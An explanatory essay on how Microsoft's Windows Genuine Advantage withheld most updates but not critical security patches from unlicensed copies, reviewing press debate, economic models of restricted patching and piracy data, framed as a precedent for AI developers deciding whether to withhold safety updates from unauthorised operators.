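# Withholding security updates from unlicensed users: the Windows Genuine Advantage precedent and AI safety updates

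## What Microsoft withheld from unlicensed copies of Windows, and what it did not

Microsoft launched Windows Genuine Advantage, a programme that checked whether copies of Windows were licensed, as an optional trial in September 2004. In July 2005 it made the check compulsory on its main download sites. Copies that failed the check, or whose owners declined it, lost access to most updates, but security fixes remained available to everyone, including people with pirated copies.

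The exception matters beyond Windows because AI developers face a similar choice. Once a model runs on computers its developer does not control, some copies may belong to people the developer never authorised, cannot identify or cannot monitor. When the developer finds a way to make the model safer, it can supply the improvement to those copies too, or withhold it to pressure the people running them to comply. Microsoft worked through the equivalent question over several years, partly in public, and reversed its position during that time.

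### Patches, keys and checks

A security update, or patch, fixes a flaw in released software that could let an attacker take over a machine or steal what is on it. Microsoft rates its patches by severity, with "Critical" as the most urgent, followed by "Important" and "Moderate". A service pack is a much larger bundle that upgrades many parts of the system at once.

A patch protects a computer only once it is installed, so it matters how users could get patches. Owners of Windows XP, the version on sale in 2004, could turn on Automatic Updates, which downloaded and installed patches in the background. They could also visit the Windows Update or Microsoft Update websites, which scanned the computer on request and offered any missing patches, or choose individual files from the Microsoft Download Center.

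Each legitimate copy of Windows came with a product key, a 25-character code on a label. Microsoft's *Description of the update for Windows Activation Technologies* describes activation as the step that verifies this key, and validation as a later online check that the copy is properly activated and genuine. Activation usually happens once because it pairs the key with a particular computer's hardware, while validation can happen repeatedly, typically when someone requests a download. Microsoft usually allows one PC per licence, so a copy can fail because its owner installed it on a second machine, a repair shop reinstalled Windows with a different key, or a seller sold a counterfeit as genuine.

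The last case was common, so people running unlicensed copies were not necessarily dishonest. *Microsoft Lowers the Boom on Illegal Windows Copies* (Galli, 2005), an article in the trade magazine eWeek, reported an estimate by Bonnie MacNaughton, a lawyer who led Microsoft's anti-piracy enforcement in the United States. She expected 12 to 13 million new PCs there to run unlicensed Windows in the following year, and thought a substantial share of the buyers would not know it. Worldwide, pirated copies made up 36 percent of the software installed on computers in 2003, according to an industry study that Microsoft often cited.

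Restricted patching is a supplier's policy of giving security updates only to licensed users. An operator is any person or organisation that runs a copy of the software.

### The quarrel over Service Pack 2

Microsoft first wavered publicly in May 2004, some months before Windows Genuine Advantage existed, over whether Service Pack 2 for Windows XP would install on pirated copies. The company was still preparing the upgrade, which was mostly about security. It switched on an improved firewall by default, made automatic patching work better, and replaced large amounts of code with versions built to defeat common attacks.

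Microsoft at first said that pirated copies of Windows XP would be able to get Service Pack 2. eWeek's *Even Pirates to Get XP SP2 Access?* quoted a Microsoft official who called it "a tough choice" but said that if somebody had a pirated copy, "it is more important to keep him safe" than to worry about the revenue. Neowin's *Microsoft: SP2 Will Not Install on Pirated Copies of XP* identified the official as Barry Goffe, a group product manager. Microsoft then took this back, and a spokesperson told Seltzer (2004), in *Microsoft Corrects*, that the reports were "not entirely true". Before installing, Service Pack 2 would check the computer's product ID against a list of IDs that Microsoft knew pirates were using, and it would stop if it found a match.

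That check used a blacklist of keys that Microsoft had already noticed in circulation and let other copies through, whereas the later programme required every copy to pass. By then, Microsoft had been refusing some unlicensed users for a while. Service Pack 1 had behaved in much the same way, and the Windows Update site collected product keys to confirm that a copy was validly licensed.

The security writer Bruce Schneier sharply criticized the reversal in *Microsoft's Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2004). He accepted that Microsoft had the right to refuse service to pirates, and he thought it sensible to withhold new features and faster performance from them. But he objected to withholding security upgrades, because an infected computer attacks other computers. "Microsoft is harming its licensed users by denying security to unlicensed users," he wrote, and he hoped that pirates would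 copy the service pack quickly.

Two days after reporting the correction, Larry Seltzer, who edited eWeek's security coverage, argued in *Do Pirates Deserve a Windows Update?* (Seltzer, 2004) that opening Windows Update to pirates would set "a terrible precedent". He granted Schneier's main point, that insecure machines endanger honest users, and compared free patches for pirates to needle exchange for drug users. But he argued that needle exchange encourages drug use by removing one of the risks, and that free patches would encourage piracy in the same way. He had heard of tools that changed a computer's product ID to get around the block, but doubted that many people used them. He thought most people were not determined thieves and that a modest obstacle would put them off.

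So the two agreed about the danger and about Microsoft's rights, at least over ordinary upgrades. They disagreed about how many people a refusal would deter compared with how much damage the rest would do, and neither offered figures.

### From optional trial to compulsory check

Windows Genuine Advantage began in September 2004 as a voluntary scheme for English-language versions of Windows. Visitors to the Download Center could have their copy checked and receive free extras if it passed. David Lazar, Microsoft's director for Genuine Windows, told BetaNews that the company was not blocking any upgrades (*Microsoft: Pirates Not Locked Out of Windows*). Users with a bad key got advice on how to become legal and could still download everything except the extras.

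In January 2005 Microsoft (2005) announced that the voluntary phase of Windows Genuine Advantage would end. More than 5 million people had taken part. From 7 February the trial would cover twenty more languages, and users of the Norwegian, Czech and Simplified Chinese versions would have to take part to get content reserved for genuine copies. In the second half of the year the check would become compulsory for all content on the Download Center and Windows Update.

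In the same announcement, Microsoft rather grudgingly exempted security updates. It would supply them through Automatic Updates, whether or not a copy had passed, to help "customers who may require more time to move to genuine Windows software". This reads like a grace period, and some of the press took it that way. eWeek's *Microsoft to Make Windows Anti-Piracy Program Mandatory* called it a "loophole" that would last for an undetermined time. An Associated Press report, relayed in Schneier's (2005) *Pirated Windows to Remain Unpatched*, described Microsoft as using access to patches as a weapon against piracy, but noted that pirates would still have some way of getting security fixes.

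By the launch on 25 July, the exemption had become broader and no longer sounded temporary. According to Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage 1.0 Goes Live* (2005), security updates would remain available to all Windows users, validated or not, through both the Download Center and Automatic Updates. Everything else on the three sites, which some 80 million customers used each month, now required validation. Lazar said that users without validated copies would lose updates for Windows Media Player, DirectX (the component that games rely on for graphics and sound), Microsoft's new anti-spyware products, and everything else except critical security fixes.

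On a first visit, the site asked the user to take part in the check. A user who agreed received a small program that ran in the web browser, or a stand-alone version for people who could not or would not run browser add-ons. The program scanned the system in the background, whereas during the trial users had to type in their key. If the copy passed, the program left a small licence file on the computer and downloads proceeded from then on. Microsoft said that the process collected nothing it could use to identify or contact the user, and it hired a German firm, TÜV-IT, to audit the privacy policy.

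Users whom Microsoft refused could get a genuine copy free if they filed a piracy report, showed proof of purchase and sent in the counterfeit disc. Those who only filed the report could buy one for $99 (Windows XP Home) or $149 (XP Professional), about half the retail price according to *Microsoft Finalizes Initial Version of Windows Genuine Advantage* (Thurrott, 2005). These terms suited deceived buyers better than deliberate pirates, who would have had to pay to regain access to a media player.

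Lazar told Galli that Microsoft left security patches out of the check for the sake of "the public health on the Internet". The company wanted a high "conversion rate", meaning that many users of pirated copies would go legal, but it was giving some of that up. Thurrott described the same motive more concretely, writing that Microsoft did not want attackers to turn pirated copies into zombie PCs, machines that a stranger controls remotely and uses in large attacks. The policy almost exactly matched the distinction Schneier had drawn the year before. *Microsoft Permits Pirated Software to Receive Security Patches* (Schneier, 2005) gave the company credit for it and added that somebody had cracked the check within 24 hours.

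### Warnings, and a line that moved

In 2006 Microsoft began checking copies of Windows on the computer itself, rather than only when people visited its download sites. If a copy failed the check, a new component showed a notice at login with a five-second delay, then repeated reminders during use. The wording became harsher over time. The programmer Jeff Atwood's Coding Horror post *You may be a victim of software counterfeiting* reproduced one of the later notices, which stated that the computer was "no longer eligible to receive select security upgrades from Microsoft" and urged the owner to click a button marked "Get Genuine".

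Atwood called the notice's wording a little misleading, since Microsoft was still supplying critical updates to every copy. The wording was literally defensible, because Microsoft was refusing unlicensed machines its anti-spyware program, Windows Defender, and the new version of its browser, Internet Explorer 7, and an ordinary person might well call both security upgrades. But an owner who read the notice quickly would have concluded that patches had stopped, and might have seen no reason to keep Automatic Updates on. The difference between the policy and the warning helped Microsoft's sales but somewhat undermined the purpose of exempting critical updates.

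Internet Explorer 7 was hard to classify as either a security update or a benefit for licensed users. For almost a year after its release, Microsoft treated it as a benefit. In October 2007, Reynolds announced on the browser team's blog, in *Internet Explorer 7 Update* (2007), that installation would no longer require validation. He explained the change as part of protecting the "entire Windows ecosystem" and pointed to the browser's filter against phishing (fake websites that collect passwords), which was blocking known phishing sites about 900,000 times a week. Readers commenting under the post suspected that competition from Firefox had more to do with it. The two motives are compatible, and either way Microsoft had given unlicensed users access to a product that was not a patch. On New Year's Day 2008, the security consultant David Harley, in *RE: microsoft updates* (2008), quoted Microsoft's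 official question-and-answer page, which still listed Internet Explorer 7 among the things that unvalidated users could not have, though it promised them critical security updates.

Windows Vista, the successor to XP, made more features depend on the check. Microsoft's *So what happened?*, written in August 2007 after a server fault had wrongly failed some genuine copies, explained that a failed copy lost the translucent Aero display, the ReadyBoost speed feature, and optional updates. Windows Defender still found threats but removed only those marked "severe". All other updates, including security patches, remained available. Early Vista also had a harsher sanction, a "reduced-functionality mode" in which only the browser worked, for an hour at a time. Microsoft dropped this mode with Vista's first service pack.

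### "All security updates go to all users"

In April 2009, amid confusion over which updates unlicensed users could get, Ryan Russell's *Windows Genuine Advantage is still genuinely bad* set out how each route treated a machine that had failed or avoided the licence check. Automatic Updates installed patches rated "Critical" but not those rated "Important" or lower. The Windows Update and Microsoft Update sites did not work at all. Patches of every grade were also available on public Microsoft web pages, and almost all of them installed without a licence check. Russell, who worked for a company selling patch-management software, credited Microsoft for this, since Red Hat, Sun and IBM required a contract and a login for some of their patches. But he objected that owners had to find the patches themselves, because few people read security bulletins and most would not install a patch they had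 to hunt for.

Within weeks Paul Cooke, a Microsoft director responsible for Windows client security, addressed the question on the Windows Security Blog. The blog has since gone offline, and the fullest surviving report of his post is Softpedia's *Windows 7 Pirates Will Be Kept Safe and Cozy by Microsoft*. G5 Cyber Security's *Microsoft explains who gets security patches* preserves the opening, which dates the post to late April, the week after the RSA security conference. Cooke called it a myth that Microsoft limited security updates to genuine users. "Let me be clear: all security updates go to all users," he wrote. Non-genuine systems could also install service packs (bundles of earlier updates), important reliability and compatibility fixes, and the newest browser, Internet Explorer 8. He named four infections, Blaster, Sasser, Zotob and Conficker, that had spread after Microsoft published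 patches for them. Copies that failed validation still could not get optional updates, and Windows 7, then close to release, would follow the same policy.

Microsoft had exempted critical fixes from validation since the day it became compulsory, nearly four years earlier, so pirated copies could already get them. Cooke restated the exemption in stronger words and described a wider version of it. The clearest change was to service packs, since Microsoft had refused one to known pirated copies in 2004 and was now offering them to everyone.

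Cooke's sentence and Russell's findings can both be true if "go to" means "are available to". The difference mattered on XP. According to 3DTested's *Microsoft: Pirated Windows 7 Will Still Get Updates*, after Cooke's post a non-genuine Vista machine could use the ordinary Windows Update control panel, but a non-genuine XP machine had only Automatic Updates and could not use the update websites. Another Microsoft document contradicted Cooke's post some weeks later. *Windows Activation Technologies in Windows 7* (2009), a June 2009 white paper for business customers, warned that "only customers with genuine Microsoft software have access to updates and support". It did not mention the exemption, which the people selling licences had an obvious reason to leave out.

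### Windows 7 and after

For Windows 7, Microsoft renamed the programme Windows Activation Technologies and made it milder. An update released on 16 February 2010 checked for more than 70 known ways of bypassing activation, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Releases Anti-Piracy Update for Windows 7* (2010), and tried to repair system files that someone had tampered with. A copy that failed the check received periodic notices but lost no functions. The update was optional, according to Thurrott's *Windows Activation Technologies Update for Windows 7* (2010).

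Microsoft continued to withhold add-on products from unlicensed copies. In September 2009 it blocked counterfeit copies of Windows from getting Security Essentials, its free antivirus program. John Pescatore, a security analyst at the research firm Gartner, saw nothing wrong with this, although the program plainly protected people, because they had substitutes. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blocks Pirates From Security Essentials Software* (2009) reported his reasoning that pirates could use one of the many other free antivirus programs, whereas they could get Windows patches only from Microsoft.

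The policy has changed little since. Shortly before Windows 10 came out, CIO's *Pirates will stay pirates, even after Windows 10 upgrade* reported that Microsoft was offering pirated copies of Windows critical security updates but not optional ones, and saw no reason to expect a change. Microsoft's support page for Windows 10 and 11 now says that Windows will "always be able to get critical security updates" even if the copy is not genuine, and reserves other updates for licensed users. "Critical" is narrower than Cooke's "all", and the page does not show whether the difference is deliberate. In 2019, when Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw that could have let a worm spread between machines, people checking whether pirated copies would get the fix were still quoting Cooke. AskWoody's *Yes, pirate copies of Win XP and Win7 can install the “wormable” BlueKeep…* concluded that they would, but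 its author disliked relying on a ten-year-old promise from someone who had left the company.

| Item | Treatment of a copy that failed the check |
|---|---|
| Patches rated "Critical" | Open since compulsory validation began in July 2005, through Automatic Updates or manual download |
| Patches with lower ratings, on XP | Open by manual download; in 2009 Automatic Updates did not install them |
| Service packs | Refused to known pirated IDs in 2004 (XP Service Pack 2); open by 2009 |
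| Internet Explorer | Version 7 refused for almost a year, then open from October 2007; version 8 open |
| Windows Defender | Refused on XP; on Vista it removed only "severe" threats |
| Security Essentials | Refused in 2009 |
| Updates for Media Player and DirectX | Refused from July 2005 |
| Optional updates | Refused, and still reserved for licensed copies |

### The argument for withholding

Microsoft never published a full argument for denying security updates to unlicensed users, and it did not adopt that policy for its most urgent fixes. The argument is still a serious one, and parts of it appeared at different points in the dispute of 2004 and 2005. Put together, it has six premises and concludes that a supplier should refuse security updates to operators who have no licence. For an AI developer, "licensed" would mean something like authorised and open to monitoring, and the update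 would be a change meant to make the model safer.

1. The operator wants the update. Refusing people something they would never have installed puts no pressure on them. A Windows patch protects the machine it runs on, so most owners had a selfish reason to want it.

2. The operator cannot get the update elsewhere. This was Pescatore's point about Windows patches, and the reason he thought refusing an antivirus program so much less serious.

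3. The supplier can tell licensed copies from unlicensed ones. If it cannot, the penalty falls on paying customers while competent pirates escape it.

4. Refusal moves operators to comply or stop. They buy a licence, or they give up the software. Seltzer thought that small obstacles deterred a lot of people, and Lazar's talk of a "conversion rate" assumed that some would pay.

5. The harm to other people is smaller than the gain. Some operators will do neither and will carry on with an unpatched copy. The damage that attackers then do through those machines has to weigh less than whatever the supplier and the public get from the operators who come round.

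6. The supplier is entitled to refuse. It owes the operator nothing, and no duty to third parties overrides its right to choose whom it serves. Seltzer was confident of this. Schneier accepted the first half and stopped short of the second where security was concerned.

The argument needs all six premises. The first four together imply that refusal would work, the fifth is that its benefits would outweigh the harm, and the sixth is that the supplier is entitled to refuse. Microsoft acted on the argument for Media Player and DirectX, where an outdated copy mainly inconveniences its owner. For critical patches, Lazar rejected the fifth premise. He expected refusal to win over some customers, but judged that the infections would do more harm than those customers were worth.

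## When withholding patches turns unlicensed users into customers

Seltzer and Schneier could not settle how many unlicensed users would start paying if Microsoft refused them patches, because neither had numbers. Economists began studying the question in 2006. They also had little data, so they built models of simplified markets in which a seller, its customers, its pirates and sometimes a hacker each do what benefits them most. These models show the conditions under which refusing patches brings in customers, and who ends up worse off when it does, but they can't be used to estimate how many people would have bought Windows.

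Older economic work on piracy tended to favor tolerating it. Software often becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call a network effect, so pirates can make a product more valuable to paying customers. But a large number of pirates also makes the software a more attractive target, because hackers who can break into one copy can break into every similar copy with almost no extra effort.

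### A seller choosing between two policies

August and Tunca (2008), in *Let the Pirates Patch?*, compared giving security patches only to licensed users with letting anyone install them. The seller chooses the policy and the price. Users decide whether to buy, pirate or do without, and whether patching is worth the time and effort. The government sets the level of enforcement, roughly the penalty a pirate can expect. All users share a network, so each unpatched machine adds to the risk for the others.

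They found that the more profitable policy depends on the danger, the enforcement, people's inclination to pirate and the cost of patching:

- Refusing pirates earns more when the security risk is high and enforcement is weak.
- It also earns more when consumers have a strong tendency to pirate.
- Where that tendency is weak, refusal pays only if enforcement is strong.
- If patching costs users little enough, letting everyone patch earns the most.

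The cases with weak enforcement or many would-be pirates fit the ordinary argument for withholding patches. If the law gives people little reason to pay, the danger of running an unpatched copy can give them one. The case with few would-be pirates is less intuitive. Withholding patches there probably converts too few people to make up for the unpatched machines, which make the product less safe for paying customers. Strong enforcement changes that because the remaining pirates are already close to buying.

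Windows with Automatic Updates turned on comes close to meeting the condition about patching costs. If those costs were that low, Microsoft may have given up less money than Lazar's remarks about public health implied, and an open policy could have been good business as well.

August and Tunca also asked which policy is best for society, counting both the benefits to users and the seller's profit. They found that open patching can be best when enforcement is weak, while refusing pirates can be best when it is strong, which they acknowledged was counterintuitive. A likely reason is that strong enforcement leaves few pirates, so refusing them patches exposes few machines and pushes some of the remaining holdouts into buying. Under weak enforcement there are many pirates, and a refusal leaves all of them open to attack. But the seller gains from refusing when enforcement is weak and risk is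 high, so it can be most tempted to withhold patches when the public would be better off receiving them.

August and Tunca found that a government can both protect intellectual property and increase the total benefit by raising enforcement and taking account of how patch restrictions affect network security. In some cases, however, stronger enforcement reduces the seller's profit.

August and Tunca showed that a seller can use patch restrictions as a substitute for investing in secure software, and that this can greatly reduce the total benefit. This is the most awkward finding for anyone who favours withholding patches. If a licence is valuable partly because it brings protection, a seller who removes the flaws at the source also removes a reason to buy. Some years earlier, Tunca had told Government Technology, a trade magazine, that the best defence against computer worms was for sellers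 to spend money on reliable, easily installed protection and make it readily available. His later work with August identified a reason why a profitable seller might not do this.

### How much the update has to be worth

Withholding an update turns an unlicensed user into a customer only if the update is worth more to that person than the price of a license. *Economic Analysis of Digital Rights Management for Software Updates* (Kim and Talalayevsky, 2010) models this with a single firm that sells a base product, which some people copy, and later releases updates that it can restrict to paying customers.

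They derived the threshold level of updates needed to make people who pirated the base product eventually buy it. The threshold rises if the pirated copy works better or the base product costs more, because a pirate with a nearly perfect copy would be paying the full price mainly to get the updates. The proportion of users who pirate does not affect the threshold, although widespread piracy gives the firm more people to convert.

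In their analysis, locking updates worked best where piracy was common, pirated copies were poor, or the base product was expensive. A high price makes each pirate harder to win over, but each one who does pay brings in more revenue. They also found that locking updates may reduce the combined benefit to firms and consumers, though they thought it would divide that benefit more fairly.

Lahiri (2012), in *Revisiting the incentive to tolerate illegal distribution of software products*, separated patches that close security holes from patches that change what the software does. A seller can give pirates both, either one or neither. Microsoft faced a similar choice with critical fixes and Media Player. Lahiri found that giving pirates neither can be the most profitable policy even when network effects are strong, contrary to the older argument for tolerating piracy. So a seller's self-interest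 does not reliably lead it to Microsoft's compromise.

### A hacker who reacts

A seller's decision about patches can also change how hard hackers try. If the seller leaves two thirds of all copies unpatched, attacking that software becomes more rewarding. *The Countervailing Incentive of Restricted Patch Distribution*, a working paper by Rahman, Kannan and Tawarmalani (2006), accounts for this effect. It gives Windows Genuine Advantage as its leading example of restricted patching and describes Microsoft as checking copies before allowing any updates or patches. But Microsoft exempted security fixes, so the paper analyses a policy that Microsoft declined to adopt for its most urgent patches.

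The government moves first and sets enforcement. The seller then sets the price and the quality of the patch, and decides who gets it. Finally, the hacker decides how hard to attack while users decide whether to buy or pirate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | A user's type, spread evenly from 0 to 1; the software is worth θ² to that user | Given |
| α | Enforcement, from 0 (none) to 1 (piracy eliminated); the share of a pirated copy's value that pirates lose to it | Government |
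| p | Price of a licence | Seller |
| x | Patch quality, from 0 to 1; the share of attacks the patch stops | Seller |
| z | 1 if everyone gets the patch, 0 if only buyers do | Seller |
| β | The hacker's effort, measured as the chance of finding a usable flaw | Hacker |
| M | How costly effort is to the hacker | Given |
| L | How costly patch quality is to the seller | Given |

A buyer gets

(1 − β(1 − x))θ² − p

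and an unlicensed user gets

(1 − β(1 − xz))θ²(1 − α).

In the buyer's line, β(1 − x) is the chance that the hacker finds a flaw and the patch fails to stop the attack. A successful attack destroys the software's value to that user. The unlicensed user pays nothing but loses the share α to enforcement. If z is 1, the patch protects both users equally. If z is 0, the unlicensed user has no patch, so the chance of a break-in is β.

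Users with a high θ have more to lose, so they buy, and those with a low θ pirate. Rahman and colleagues write θ̄ for the type of user who is indifferent between buying and pirating. Everyone with a θ above θ̄ buys, so the share of buyers is 1 − θ̄.

The hacker gains θ from breaking into the machine of a user of type θ. Effort costs −M log(1 − β), which climbs without limit as β approaches 1, so no hacker ever succeeds with certainty. The hacker adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at

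β = 1 − 2M / (1 − x(1 − (1 − z)θ̄²)).

If this is negative, the hacker does not attack. When everyone has the patch, the denominator is 1 − x, so a good patch can deter the hacker. When only buyers have it, the denominator is 1 − x(1 − θ̄²), which is larger and grows with the number of unlicensed users. A larger denominator means a higher β, so withholding the same patch from pirates encourages attacks, which buyers face too.

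The paper assumes that a hacker gains less from a break-in than the victim loses, but its formulas give the reverse, because θ is at least as large as θ² for every type between 0 and 1. This gives the hacker a stronger incentive to attack than the authors intended. The discrepancy does not directly affect their measure of social benefit, which excludes the hacker's gains.

### What hackers do for the seller

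Rahman and colleagues identified two opposite effects of hacking on the seller. Attacks make the software less valuable to buyers, which they called the adverse effect. Under a restricted policy, attacks also make pirated copies worse, which helps to sell licences. They called this the countervailing effect.

A little algebra shows when each one wins. Leaving the price aside, the advantage of a licensed copy over a pirated one under restriction is θ² multiplied by

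α + β(x − α).

If the patch quality x is greater than enforcement α, more hacking widens the buyer's advantage over the pirate, so the seller can charge more. If α is greater than x, more hacking narrows the advantage, because heavy enforcement has already removed most of a pirated copy's value and hackers can destroy more of the buyer's value than the pirate's. Under open patching, the advantage is α(1 − β(1 − x)), which hacking can only shrink.

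This matches the paper's results on profit. With weak enforcement, the seller earns more by restricting the patch, charges a higher price, and makes a better patch. Above some level of enforcement, price and profit are higher if the seller gives the patch to everyone. That level is lower when hacking is more expensive. When a good patch is costly to make and enforcement is intense, the seller gets no benefit from the hacker and prefers to keep the hacker out.

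The authors measured social benefit as the benefit to all users, including pirates, minus the seller's cost of making the patch. Payments from buyers to the seller cancel out. They found that restricting patches can raise this total when enforcement is weak. The total is highest when enforcement is moderate and the seller is required to patch everyone. It is lower under intense enforcement, which destroys much of the value that pirates get from the software. The authors did not count what enforcement costs the government.

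They solved the open case exactly. The restricted case was too complicated for that, so they searched by computer, trying 10,000 combinations of price and patch quality for each setting of enforcement and the two costs.

### A worked example

Suppose the patch stops 80 percent of attacks (x = 0.8), enforcement is weak (α = 0.1) and the hacker's cost is M = 0.139. These illustrative figures do not come from the paper.

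If everyone gets the patch, the formula for the hacker's effort gives 1 − 0.278/0.2, which is negative, so the hacker makes no effort. A pirated copy is then worth 90 percent as much as a licensed one. At a price of 0.044, the indifferent user has θ̄ = 2/3. That user values the licensed software at 0.444 and nets 0.40 by either buying or pirating. The third of users with a higher θ buy.

If the seller refuses the patch to pirates and a third of users still buy, two thirds of all copies are unprotected. The denominator of the hacker's fraction rises from 0.2 to 0.556, and β from zero to 0.5. The hacker breaks into 50 percent of unlicensed machines but only 10 percent of buyers' machines, because the patch stops four attacks in five. The licensed copy's advantage increases from 0.1 to 0.45 (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7), so the indifferent user will now pay 0.20.

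Withholding patches brings the hacker back, and the seller charges customers for protection. The seller's revenue rises four and a half times, from about 0.015 to 0.067. The total value that users get from the software, before subtracting what they pay, falls from about 0.32 to 0.26. Unlicensed users lose half of the value they had. Buyers lose about a tenth and pay much more for a product that has become less safe.

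Refusing patches converts no unlicensed users in this example, because the seller raises its price to capture the whole effect of the refusal. If the seller had kept the price at 0.044, about 57 percent of users would have bought, and the hacker's effort would have been only 0.2 because there would have been fewer unprotected copies to attack. Refusal does work as its supporters hope if the price of complying stays low. But a profit-seeking seller has little reason to keep it low, because revenue at 0.044 would be about 0.025, well under half of what the higher price brings in.

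The same trade-off could arise for an AI developer that wants oversight rather than money. Instead of charging a price, it would demand something such as registration or monitoring before supplying an update. The more it demands, the fewer operators will comply under any given threat.

### When the seller chooses the patch

The example fixes patch quality at 0.8 and sets the two prices so that a third of users buy in both cases. This makes the hacker's response easy to see, but it leaves out the reason Rahman and colleagues could find that restriction benefits society. In their model, the seller chooses both the quality and the price, and may not choose to make a good patch for everybody.

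Enforcement in the example is 0.1. If pirates get the patch too, the seller can charge for only about a tenth of the benefit from improving it. If there were no enforcement and pirates got the patch, licensed and pirated copies would be identical and nobody would pay. Restricting the patch lets the seller charge for more of the improvement, which gives the seller a reason to make one.

The results below come from solving the equations with the same enforcement and hacker cost, and letting the seller choose. The more expensive patch has L = 0.01, the cost that Rahman and colleagues used in their charts. The cheaper one has L = 0.004.

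| | Dearer patch, everyone gets it | Dearer patch, buyers only | Cheaper patch, everyone gets it | Cheaper patch, buyers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch quality | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Price | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Users who buy | 33% | 26% | 33% | 24% |
| Break-ins, buyers | 40% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| Break-ins, unlicensed users | 40% | 56% | 0% | 55% |
| Seller's profit | 0.005 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.066 |
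| Users' total value minus patch cost | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

With the more expensive patch, restriction is slightly better for society, because a seller that has to serve everyone makes such a weak patch that the hacker stays and breaks into 40 percent of all machines. With the cheaper patch, a seller that has to serve everyone makes one just good enough to drive the hacker away, and open distribution is far better. The seller prefers to restrict in both cases, so its preference doesn't show which policy is better for society.

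August and Tunca reach nearly the opposite result for governments, finding that open patching may be best when enforcement is weak. Users in their model weigh the cost of patching. In the working paper by Rahman and colleagues, users always install the patch, but its quality depends on what the seller can earn from it. The benefit of restriction in the table comes entirely from the assumption that the seller would otherwise produce a poor patch. That seems doubtful for Windows, because Microsoft had large corporate customers to satisfy whether or not pirates received the same patch. I would therefore give the result favouring restriction less weight there, though it could matter for a small developer that struggles to pay for fixes at all.

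The two papers also seem to disagree about whether withholding patches makes a seller invest more or less in security, but both can be right. A seller that profits from the difference between protected and unprotected copies has a reason to make a good patch, but less reason to make the original software safe without one.

### Restriction can produce more pirates

The same three economists published a revised version in *Management Science* in 2016, as *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution*. They pointed out that prior work on patch restrictions had assumed that the hacker's effort did not depend on who gets the patch. They again let that effort vary, and paid more attention to how many people buy. A seller that restricts patches may profit most by raising the price and selling fewer copies, which can leave more pirates than if it gave patches to everyone.

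The table above shows a small version of this. With either patch, about a third of users buy a licence when everyone gets the patch, and about a quarter do when only buyers get it. Piracy rises from 67 percent to roughly 75 percent even though pirated copies have become much more dangerous. Licences have improved relative to pirated copies, but the price has risen by more than that improvement is worth to many of the people in between.

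This is the most direct challenge to the premise that refusal moves people to comply. Seltzer's reasonable assumption that making piracy less attractive would leave fewer pirates holds only if the seller does not use its stronger position to charge more. According to an abstract for a seminar on the 2016 paper, a government that understands this may want to adjust its anti-piracy efforts so that the seller makes choices that are better for society.

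Microsoft's free and half-price copies in 2005 worked against this effect. In the model's terms, they lowered the price of complying for the people Microsoft was pressuring. A supplier that wants conversions more than revenue would do the same.

### What happened to Windows piracy

Microsoft kept critical patches available to unlicensed users, so nobody can observe how many would have paid for them if it had withheld them. The evidence from Windows concerns weaker forms of pressure.

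Athey and Stern (2015), in *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy*, had unusually good data, partly because both were consulting researchers to Microsoft. More than 400 million computers running Windows 7 sent Microsoft licence information through the automatic update system in 2011 and 2012, and Athey and Stern studied a sample of 10 million. They counted a machine as pirated only if it failed every check they could observe, so a machine whose owner later installed a valid key counted as licensed. They also excluded large organisations with volume licences.

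Just over 25 percent of the machines were pirated. The average across the 95 countries, weighted equally, was just under 40 percent. These are probably underestimates, since pirates may be more likely to turn off automatic updates. But they show that a great many unlicensed users were taking updates from Microsoft, or at least had not turned them off. Withholding Windows updates would have taken away something these people were using.

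It is much less clear whether they would have paid. During the period, several countries blocked the Pirate Bay, then the largest source of pirated media. Athey and Stern found no evidence that this or other enforcement changed the rate of Windows piracy. Pirates could presumably find the same files elsewhere, so the result doesn't rule out that other kinds of pressure could work. Athey and Stern also thought a cheaper edition might not have helped much, because most pirates were using Windows Ultimate, the most advanced version, for free.

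They found that piracy was higher where broadband was faster and more accessible, which suggests that convenience mattered. Average income had no significant effect once they controlled for the quality of a country's institutions and its broadband. Refusing patches to pirates would have produced few customers if most of them had been too poor to buy the software, but the income finding leaves open the possibility that a fair number could have paid.

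Bin Gu, a professor who studied the global software industry, was more pessimistic. According to CIO Insight's *Steal This Software*, the study *How Much Anti-Piracy Effort is Too Much?* concluded that many users of pirated software would be unlikely to pay under any circumstances. "The pirates are not going to convert and become your customers," Gu told the magazine. He recommended that companies focus on large corporations instead, and warned them against pressing governments hard for enforcement in countries where they face a lot of competition.

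Microsoft's own accounts suggest modest success. Directions on Microsoft (2007), an analysis service, reported that Windows revenue in the third quarter of 2007 was 25 percent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft attributed the unexpected growth to strong PC sales, and Directions on Microsoft listed Windows Genuine Advantage among the other factors that helped. For the year to June 2008, Microsoft's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reported that commercial and retail licensing of Windows grew by $209 million, or 8 percent, mainly because of agreements with large organisations and anti-piracy efforts in emerging markets. Even if anti-piracy work had produced the whole increase, it would have contributed little more than 1 percent of the year's $16.9 billion in Windows revenue.

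Unlicensed PCs were still a problem for Microsoft that year. Windows revenue fell 24 percent in one quarter, and Chris Liddell, the company's chief financial officer, pointed to growing shipments of unlicensed machines, according to CRN's *Microsoft: Vista Sales Pass 140 Million Mark*. The programme won whatever customers it did while unlicensed users could still get critical patches. This supports putting some pressure on unlicensed users, but doesn't show how many more would have paid if Microsoft had also withheld security patches.

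### Assumptions that matter outside the models

Rahman and colleagues modelled a single seller. A user who dislikes the price can pirate its software but cannot switch to a competitor's or get a patch from anyone else. Nobody in the model gives up the software, because pirating it costs nothing and always leaves the user with some value. Those who argue for withholding expect refused operators to comply or stop. The model allows only for compliance, although competition could make leaving the more common response.

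Everyone in the model also wants the patch because it protects the value of their own copy, so withholding it gives unlicensed users a reason to buy a license. The equations would be quite different for an update that mostly protected other people, and the model doesn't establish whether AI operators want the updates a developer might withhold. If an operator gets nothing from an update, withholding it adds nothing to the advantage of having a license.

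In the model, unpatched copies harm others only because the hacker tries harder when more copies are exposed. The model leaves out Schneier's main objection, that infected machines attack other machines. Refusing patches could therefore do more damage than the model predicts, depending on how far real infections spread from unpatched copies.

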